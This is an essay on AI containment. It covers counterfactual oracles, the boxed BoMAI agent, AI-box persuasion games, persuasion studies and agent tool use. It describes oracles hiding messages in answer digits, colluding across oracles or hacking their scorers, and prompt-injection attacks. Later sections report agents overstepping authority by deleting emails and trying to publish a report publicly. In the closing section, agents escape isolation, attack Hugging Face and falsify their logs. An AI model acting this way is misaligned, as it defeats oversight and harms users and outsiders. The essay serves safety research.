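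*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so that each gains only what the others lose. A predictor would gain no advantage by making the world easier to predict, because its rivals would benefit too.

### The erasure event

The counterfactual oracle is a more thorough remedy, because it earns a reward only for forecasts that nobody could have acted on. In the version by Armstrong and O'Rourke, it works as follows:

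1. People ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
2. With a small probability, a random event called an erasure, E, hides the answer from everyone.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the real value of F and scores the answer against it.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

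The reward is therefore:

R = I_E S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule for numbers, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. If F has an expected value of m, the expected score is:

−(variance of F) − (m − o)²

In an erasure, the oracle's answer cannot change the variance, which measures how widely F spreads around m. The best the oracle can do is answer m, which makes the second term zero. An ordinary oracle, scored on forecasts that people read, could also raise its score by reducing the variance, which gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable.

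The reward is zero without an erasure, so the oracle's best answer depends only on what F will be if one happens. That answer is E(F|E), the expected value of F given an erasure. It does not depend on o, because nobody reads o in an erasure. Making erasures rarer scales down the expected reward for every answer by the same factor, so the best answer stays the same.

A message that persuades its readers to release the oracle earns no reward, because it works only if somebody reads it, and answers that are read aren't scored. So, unlike with a low-bandwidth oracle, developers can allow long answers and ask many questions at once by adding up the scores. But the 2^k bound no longer offers any protection, so safety depends entirely on the reward.

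The oracle also must not be able to tell whether an erasure is coming. If it could tell that people would read its answer, every answer would score zero, and it would have no reason to give a useful one.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* identifies the design as a form of supervised learning, a common machine-learning method that trains a system to match known correct answers. Here the developers collect those answers from randomly chosen cases for as long as the oracle is in use. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that the approach also works for a system that predicts the next item in a sequence and has no reward function.

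### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and each company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast.

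The company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast, so the oracle learns to answer 6. That forecast is correct if it is erased before anyone reads it. When people read it, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8. A forecast that comes true when published must satisfy x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5.

The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the forecast. If its predictions for erasures are perfect, every company whose forecast is published will earn 1.3 times the predicted profit. An investor could still use the forecasts to rank companies correctly, but would be misled about how much to pay for their shares.

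Whether this is a defect depends on what the reader wants to know. A health official deciding whether to issue a warning needs to know how far a disease would spread without one, and the counterfactual answer is close to that, but a company planning next year's production needs to know the profit it will actually make. The experiment also does not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because its network, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, could not have planned any.

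### Questions that need no reader

After an erasure, an automated system must be able to score the answer without help from anyone who has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. If erasures happen 1 percent of the time, a hospital that asks 100 such questions should expect to run about one trial without the oracle's advice.

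Answers can be scored even less often when the question is which option to choose. Armstrong suggests asking which of a million AI safety projects would most reliably do better than another, and committing to fund two projects at random after an erasure. But people can use the results to score the oracle's choice only if that project is one of the two. If the oracle's choice has to come up as the first of the two, and erasures happen 1 percent of the time, people can score about one answer in 100 million. An oracle that already understood the world might not need more feedback than that, but nobody could train one this way.

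The scoring system also has to resist manipulation. In the discussion under *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one reader doubted that anyone could build an automated system secure against a superintelligence. An answer might exploit a flaw in the scorer to receive full marks, and people could not check because nobody is allowed to read a scored answer. Such an attack would be much easier with a page of text graded by another machine-learning model than with a single number, which leaves little room for it.

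### The winning questions

Armstrong's contest also offered $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle. Wei Dai won it for several entries that used the oracle to speed up difficult human work. One was to ask the oracle for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, during some future period if nobody saw the answer.

Suppose the period is a month. After an erasure, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program compares the oracle's answer with the posts that get the most votes. Without an erasure, researchers can immediately read what would otherwise have taken them a month to write, then build on it and ask again.

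The entry is appealing because the ideas should be no stranger than those people would have come up with themselves. This also limits how good the ideas can be, although saving a month in nearly every round would add up quickly. Wei Dai acknowledged that the oracle might attack the program that judges similarity, and that people might then have to use a simpler one. Another reader asked what would happen if a different AI wrote some of the posts to manipulate people. Wei Dai suggested having the oracle predict a research team's private forum instead.

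In another entry, Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then carrying out the recommendation. The committee could also recommend further questions. Wei Dai called this "Superintelligent Agents", a fair name because the arrangement as a whole acts in the world, even though the oracle still only makes predictions.

### Oracles that act for one another

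The reader cousin_it submitted a similar question. After an erasure, people would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, and the oracle would predict that message. cousin_it then noticed a danger that affects counterfactual oracles generally.

After an erasure, a misaligned AI might take over the scoring, as it might with a low-bandwidth oracle. It could then give full marks to an answer containing instructions to build the AI sooner. Nobody reads an erased answer, but the oracle has to answer without knowing whether its answer will be erased. Usually it isn't, so people read the instructions and might follow them.

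The misaligned AI gains nothing in its own world by rewarding the oracle. It would do so only for the sake of a different world, where people read the answer. Armstrong notes that an AI concerned only with its own future would not do this. If the misaligned AI did reward the oracle, a series of oracles could pass the instructions further and further back in time, as long as each one was waiting for its score when the next gave its answer.

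With two oracles, this scoring method could fail even if no misaligned AI is already on the way. According to *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, each oracle could hide in the last digits of its answer the design of an AI that would give the other oracle full marks. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being erased, people will read the second oracle's answer in 99 percent of the cases where the first one's is erased.

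One commenter thought this could happen without anything like a bargain. Say one oracle forecasts share prices and the other crop yields, and each simulates a world in which it gives no answer. In the first oracle's simulation, the crop forecast has already led people to build a hostile AI, which manipulates share prices to spell out its own code. The first oracle reports those prices, and the second reasons the same way about crops. Each forecast is accurate for the world its oracle simulated.

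A single random draw could erase the answers of all oracles whose scoring periods overlap. Each oracle would then be predicting a world in which nobody reads any of their answers. This is easy within one laboratory, but rival companies would have to agree to share the draw. Without an agreement, two separate draws, each with a 1 percent chance of erasure, would erase both oracles' answers only once in 10,000 times.

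For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Customers who have paid for a forecast will be tempted to ask again, so one commenter proposed "erasure insurance" to compensate those who don't receive one. Armstrong also suggests limiting forecasts to a few minutes ahead, so that a hostile AI would have to take over within minutes to affect the score, but this would rule out most of the questions people want to ask.

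### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, let a person read every answer before scoring it, but keep that person in the room until the scoring is over. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are 0.

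BoMAI chooses its text only to maximize its reward in the current episode. Its text cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the rewards are final. Gaining power outside would therefore not increase its reward, even if it could work out exactly how to do so.

The operator has to judge the answer inside the room, so BoMAI cannot be rewarded for correctly forecasting next year's profits, although a counterfactual oracle can. BoMAI is better suited to work that people can assess by reading, such as an argument or a research proposal.

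The design has a loophole, because BoMAI has to learn from experience what its reward is. It might learn that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number a certain memory cell in the computer ends up holding, since both fit its experience equally well. In the second case, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell.

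To close the loophole, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model's starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory it needs and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, each extra unit of memory makes a model 100 times less likely at the start. A model in which only the room matters can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, which should take less memory than tracking both the room and the outside world.

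Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. They prove that the probability that BoMAI will use only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it is learning.

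The safety theorem assumes that a true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers, and that any sufficiently accurate but non-benign model needs more memory than the true one. To satisfy the first assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody can build it as described. For the second, Cohen and colleagues looked at the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. This gives the general idea some support, but those game-like tasks are much simpler than modeling the whole world.

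The theorem also does not cover the episodes before BoMAI settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it learns enough about the outside to make plans there. This seems plausible, though they call their own argument "hand-waving".

BoMAI still has an incentive to deceive the operator about the quality of its work, since a convincing wrong answer gets as much reward as a right one. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can find the fault later, ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, and become better judges over time. I think this underrates the harm a single bad answer can do. The operator could approve a convincing but faulty dam design, and the dam could fail years later and drown people, even though BoMAI had nothing to gain from the flood.

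BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room.

### Resets and what training produces

A counterfactual oracle shuts down after each answer, and its developers can restart it from a saved copy with no memory of the last question. BoMAI remembers every earlier episode but stops counting the rewards from them. Resetting a counterfactual oracle leaves its aims unchanged, as with the yes-or-no oracle that Häggström examined. The oracle also has to run for a while to produce its answer, and one reader worried that it might copy itself elsewhere before the reset.

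Rewarding only the current answer therefore matters more than erasing the memory, but Christiano's doubt about whether training produces a system that follows its reward applies here too. Readers of Demski's story disagreed about whether even a plain predictor would seek out self-fulfilling forecasts. One argued that the predictor would have no special awareness of itself and could not know what it was about to predict. Another replied that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself.

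Training on erasures discourages habitual self-fulfilling forecasts. In the experiment with fictional companies, an oracle that answered 10.5 instead of 6 would have a squared error of 20.25 every time the system scored it. A hidden message adds much less error. If the oracle answers 6.001 and the last digit is part of a message, the squared error is 0.000001.

Rare misbehaviour is even harder to train away. If 1 percent of answers are erased, a system that waits for one good opportunity to give a harmful answer has a 99 percent chance that people will read that answer and it will not be scored. Raising the erasure rate to 50 percent would reduce that chance to 50 percent, but people would then lose half of the answers.

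## Free text read by people

Most people who use AI read whatever text it writes, ask follow-up questions and act on the answers, without a list of allowed replies, a proof checker or a sealed room. The 2^k bound is too large to be useful here, because even two words chosen freely from a dictionary of 50,000 carry about 31 bits. Safety depends instead on what the text leads its readers to do.

### Physics calculations for under $3

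A written answer can be worth a day of an expert's work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from researchers in many areas of theoretical physics. One is to find the width of the patterns that first develop when a fluid flows over a flat plate. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialties would take much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3.

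Besides writing text, Astra could search the web and run its own programs before answering. Without web search, it could still run programs on an isolated computer, and it solved 46 problems at about $1.90 each. In both cases, Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answer.

They thought at first that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions and concluded that Astra's answers were right.

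The problems all extended known results, and people had already turned them into well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues think current agents lack physicists' sense of which questions are interesting, so people still have to choose what to ask. This limitation matters little to a physicist who already has a question.

### Advice, instructions and designs

A system can use text to change what people believe or want, explain how to do something, or give people a design to build. Most of the research is about persuasion, but many readers have already decided to act and only want to know how.

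People often do what a chatbot suggests. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, in which participants discussed a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Later, 75 percent of them reported following its advice, though it did not improve their well-being. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the rate at 60 percent when the problem was severe and the stakes were high.

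Readers do not follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, describes an earlier experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. This is limited protection against a capable system, which could give good-sounding reasons for bad advice.

How well instructions work also depends on the reader's skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on a trial in which beginners attempted complex tasks in a real laboratory. Access to chatbots did not make them more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks, but this is weak evidence because so few people finished in either group. It did help them get further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. An AI that could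 hire a skilled reader would avoid this difficulty.

A reader may understand each step of a design and still not know everything the finished product will do. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could offer brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills". Suppose a company asks an AI for a better battery and builds the one the AI describes. The battery passes every test, but after five years it starts to release a toxic gas. The battery does store more energy, so the AI did not have to persuade anyone of anything false.

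The physics results suggest how such a flaw could go unnoticed. Chandra and colleagues found the experts' mistakes because two answers disagreed. A company with only the AI's design would have nothing to compare it with, and fewer people can produce an independent design as AI gets better at designing things.

### The AI-box games

The classic worry about text is that an AI will persuade a person to release it from containment. Yudkowsky tried to show that this was possible by playing the AI in a series of games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarizes the rules. Another person plays the gatekeeper, and the two exchange text for two hours. The gatekeeper loses by knowingly agreeing to release the AI, and wins by holding out until the end. The person playing the AI may not offer real bribes or make real threats.

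Yudkowsky won three of five AI box games, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. In the first two, in 2002, the gatekeepers stood to gain only $10 and $20 by holding out, and both gave in. He later played three more for larger sums and lost two. He published no transcripts, so nobody else can examine how he won. Other people have played since, including Tuxedage, who reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*

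These games are good evidence that a person determined to keep the box closed can be talked into opening it, but they don't reliably show how often that would happen. The gatekeepers were volunteers who knew that no real AI would escape if they gave in. But they also knew that their opponent would spend two hours trying to get out, whereas the user of a real system might suspect nothing.

### AI against expert persuaders

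In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

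| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

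The debaters had also chosen the issues, and the best of them could win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its prompt and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours of this coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, this number strongly predicted how far people changed their minds.

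A limit on output therefore reduces persuasion well before the 2^k bound offers any protection. However, participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower for how much they had learned, and it was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

The AI's inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as its accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought it had made things up.

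The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

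### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. Ordinary users seldom ask for this. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for everyday use and let people get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

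- One group kept an ordinary chatbot.
- Another had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The rest used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote by the participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert argument would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

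One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and after five weeks they added prompts encouraging them to discuss the economy. Even so, 40 percent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

The covert arguments also had little effect on people who saw them. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on participants who had at least one persuasive conversation, still far below 0.36. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people respond to a large volume of claims.

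The comparison is somewhat biased against the covert chatbot, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was larger, at 0.099, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same prompts over time and look for changes. Such audits would work better against a company that slants everyone's answers than against an AI that targets one user.

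Neither experiment tests whether an AI can persuade someone to release it. In both, people told the AI what to argue for, and the participants had little to lose by changing their minds. The covert chatbot's main difficulty was finding a chance to bring up its topic, but an engineer testing an AI's containment has already raised the subject. The researchers also measured averages over large groups, while an AI trying to escape may need to persuade only one person. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 0.1 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of them would is 63 percent.

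### Advice that attackers can also read

An honest AI with no self-interested goals can still cause harm through text, because it often cannot tell who is asking. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give the example of a user who asked Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy. The model refused. But when the user claimed to be expecting this treatment themselves and to want to prepare for it, the model listed the tactics, such as correcting someone in public over small things.

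A cleverer AI might find advice that helps only the person under attack. Mattsson and colleagues prove that this is not always possible. They consider contests between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, a guard can watch one of two warehouse gates each night, and a burglar chooses which to try. These are the guard's chances of stopping the burglar:

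| | Burglar tries north | Burglar tries south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard watches north | 90% | 30% |
| Guard watches south | 50% | 90% |

The guard's best plan is to watch the north gate on a random 40 percent of nights, which stops the burglar 66 percent of the time at either gate. Any other percentage would stop the burglar less often at one of the gates.

Now suppose the burglar reads this plan. The burglar's own best plan is to try the north gate with a probability q that makes the guard's two choices equally good:

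0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.5q + 0.9(1 − q)

The solution is q = 0.6. However the guard behaves, this burglar gets in at least 34 percent of the time.

With two gates, both people can work this out by hand. With thousands of possible patrols and routes, the hard part is finding the few that the best plans use. The defender's plan reveals them, in three steps:

1. The attacker notes which options the defender's plan uses.
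2. The attacker works out which attacks do best against that plan. Unless the game contains unusual coincidences in its payoffs, there are exactly as many of these as there are options in the plan.
3. The attacker mixes those attacks so that all the defender's options in the plan are equally good. This takes only a system of linear equations, which is much easier to solve in parallel than the original problem is believed to be.

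If public advice always gives the defender enough information to play optimally, it also gives the attacker enough. This theorem assumes that the attacker can calculate anything the defender can and can also solve linear equations, and that both can read and interpret the advice.

The guard in the example stops 66 percent of burglaries whatever the burglar has read, so the theorem does not mean that publishing the advice hurts a defender who follows it. The people at risk are the guards of similar warehouses who have not seen the advice and were relying on burglars to choose badly.

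In another game, shared advice is simply useless. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and attacker each search one. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets all of it. Otherwise they get half each. With no advice, neither player has an advantage, so each expects 1/2. If the AI privately tells the defender where to look, the attacker still guesses wrong half the time and leaves the defender with everything. The other half of the time they share it, so the defender expects:

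½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

If the attacker hears the advice too, they both go to the right place and each gets 1/2, the same as if the AI had told them nothing.

Defenders do better if the AI can choose which facts to publish. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, a defender who knows the situation can always win, and in the other two, an attacker who knows it can. Announcing the situation every time gives each side half the wins. If the AI instead announces only the situations that favour the defender, and otherwise says only that the situation is one of the other two, the defender wins every time in the first pair and half the time in the second. That again comes to 3/4 overall, but this time the advice is public.

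In software security, news that a free update fixes a flaw mostly helps defenders, while a working method of attack mostly helps attackers until the update is ready. But many facts help both sides, and finding the best set to publish can be computationally hard.

An AI can also reveal information by staying silent. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, an attacker who does not know whether the defender is strong or weak makes only a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. The game then adds an AI that wants to help and can prove the defender's strength. When the defender is strong, the AI says so and the attacker stays away. When the AI says nothing, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender's payoff is now 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5. The defender would have been better off if the AI could have committed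 in advance to saying nothing.

One way around the theorem is to find out who is asking. Developers already initially release some of their most capable models only to approved users. A chatbot could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer easily, although an attacker can invent a story. If the defender has a secret key, the AI can encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. All these methods give up some of the openness that makes a public chatbot useful.

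### Precautions in asking questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who question an oracle should ask narrow questions, prefer answers they can check and solutions they can reverse, and avoid long conversations.

A narrow question gives an oracle less choice in what to tell people and makes its answer easier to compare with those of other oracles. The companion paper suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, because a lie works only if they all tell the same one. Two honest oracles will agree on the melting point of an alloy but may write quite different plans for reducing poverty, so a difference between plans reveals little about whether either oracle is lying.

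The companion paper proposes asking an oracle only questions that people could answer themselves, like Yampolskiy's "safe questions", and then testing perhaps a thousand of its answers. People should pick which answers to test at random after the oracle has replied, so that it cannot behave well only on those questions. If 1 percent of its answers were wrong, the chance that a random thousand would all pass is about 1 in 23,000, but if one in 10,000 were wrong, the chance would be about 90 percent. Testing therefore gives a good estimate of how reliable an oracle usually is, but a dishonest one could still save its lies for a few important questions.

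Physics calculations fit these precautions well because each question has one answer, and another physicist can repeat the work before anyone builds something with the result. But avoiding conversation may make the answers less accurate. Chandra and colleagues expect that feedback from a researcher over several exchanges would make even the weakest systems they tested substantially more accurate.

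By July 2025, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. About 49 percent of messages asked for information or advice, 40 percent asked it to do a task such as writing, and 11 percent expressed thoughts or feelings. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) followed 449 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and compared their first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months later. The share of conversations in which they expressed themselves rose by 13.7 percentage points, while the share in which they asked for information or advice fell by 10.6. People who keep using a chatbot seem to shift away from questions whose answers someone could check.

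Some users ignore all the precautions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. One group of users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending, and they appeared to use the messages with little or no change. Nobody can check such advice in advance or unsend a message the other person has read. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and felt the words were not their own.

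Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. As far as anyone knows, the model was not pursuing any plan. But these users gave it detailed control over part of their lives through a text box, though it had not sought this.

Users are unlikely to correct this themselves. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trains its models on such ratings may encourage the conversations that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised people to avoid.

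## Code, tools and network access

The people who sent their partners messages written by Claude had to press "send" themselves. An AI agent can act without a person doing this, because a program carries out what the model writes.

The model inside an agent produces only text, as a chatbot does. Developers surround it with a program that works in a loop:

1. The program gives the model its task, a list of tools, and the format for requesting each one.
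2. The model writes some text. If part of it is in the right format, such as `read_file("march_sales.csv")`, the program treats that part as a command.
3. The program carries out the command.
4. It adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model writes again.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as running tools in a loop on the user's machine. Suppose a shop owner asks why sales fell in March. A chatbot can suggest what to look for, while an agent can open the sales file, write a program to compare the months, read the error message when it fails, fix the program, and report that one branch was closed for two weeks.

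### No reader in between

An agent's mistakes take effect immediately. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, in which Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait was apparently lost when the agent condensed everything to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

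If a chatbot had forgotten the same instruction, Yue would have received a list of emails and lost none of them. Such lapses are not rare in tests. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of several thousand runs, though such a figure depends heavily on the situations tested.

An agent may also choose another route on its own when the intended one fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. A person would probably have tried the drive again later.

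The loop also lets outsiders write to the model. When an agent opens a web page, the page's text becomes part of the model's input, and it may contain instructions that somebody planted there. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 of these attacks ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 19 percent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's agent Codex, when the model had full access to its tools, and in 5.8 percent when an automated reviewer checked its actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with a similar check, and almost none succeeded without it. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would put the true success rate below about 0.4 percent, but ten repeats of one attack provide less evidence than ten different attacks. OpenAI released a new version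 of its reviewer after the test.

### Wider channels from 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only exchange text. OpenAI began letting it browse the web and run code in 2023, and in October 2024 Anthropic released a trial version of Claude that could operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the mouse and typing. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a model that researches topics on the internet in many steps and writes programs to analyze what it finds. Codex followed in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that Codex's active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users of Claude Code to approve each action, unless they chose otherwise, and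 in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The tools stayed the same, but fewer actions needed a person's approval before taking effect. Anthropic's change is an example of the choice described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which argues that developers can decide how much autonomy to give an agent however capable it is.

### What tools add

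The cleanest way to measure how much a tool adds is to give one model the same tasks with and without it. The physics test described earlier allows this comparison for web search, which added only three correct answers out of 50. But the questions were self-contained calculations, so there was little to look up.

Much of an agent's work is impractical if the model can only output text. A person could in theory copy each of the model's commands into a computer and paste back the result, but if a task takes 200 commands and each exchange takes 30 seconds, the copying alone takes 100 minutes.

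OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for work of this kind in the company's laboratory. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated share of research tasks agents completed without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October 2026, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

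The agents had tools in both March and October, so the rise does not measure what the tools contributed. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the rise may come from better delegation. The figures do show how much work a current model can finish when its text has direct effects. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, and the same researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

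People still directed much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range between January and July needed someone to step in at least once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In September, OpenAI also said in Fortune (2026) that people set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

### The Hugging Face break-in

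In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them managed to communicate. Within a few days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a separate company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

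Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment.

The agents communicated through a shared service that they needed for ordinary work and that nobody had designed to isolate its users. This is Lampson's covert channel on a large scale. Isolating 1,200 agents means preventing communication between any of their 719,400 pairs, but one shared service was enough to connect them all. Developers have far fewer such services to worry about when an agent can only print text.

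METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group. This is a concern for designs such as the low-bandwidth oracle, which rely on each system pursuing only the reward for its own answer. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also falsified parts of the log of their own actions, always on a small scale.

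The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, and one of the models was an internal one that the company describes as highly persistent. An agent booking train tickets is much less likely to behave this way. The counts are also approximate, since METR's investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Still, the isolation was meant to withstand this kind of pressure, and it failed.

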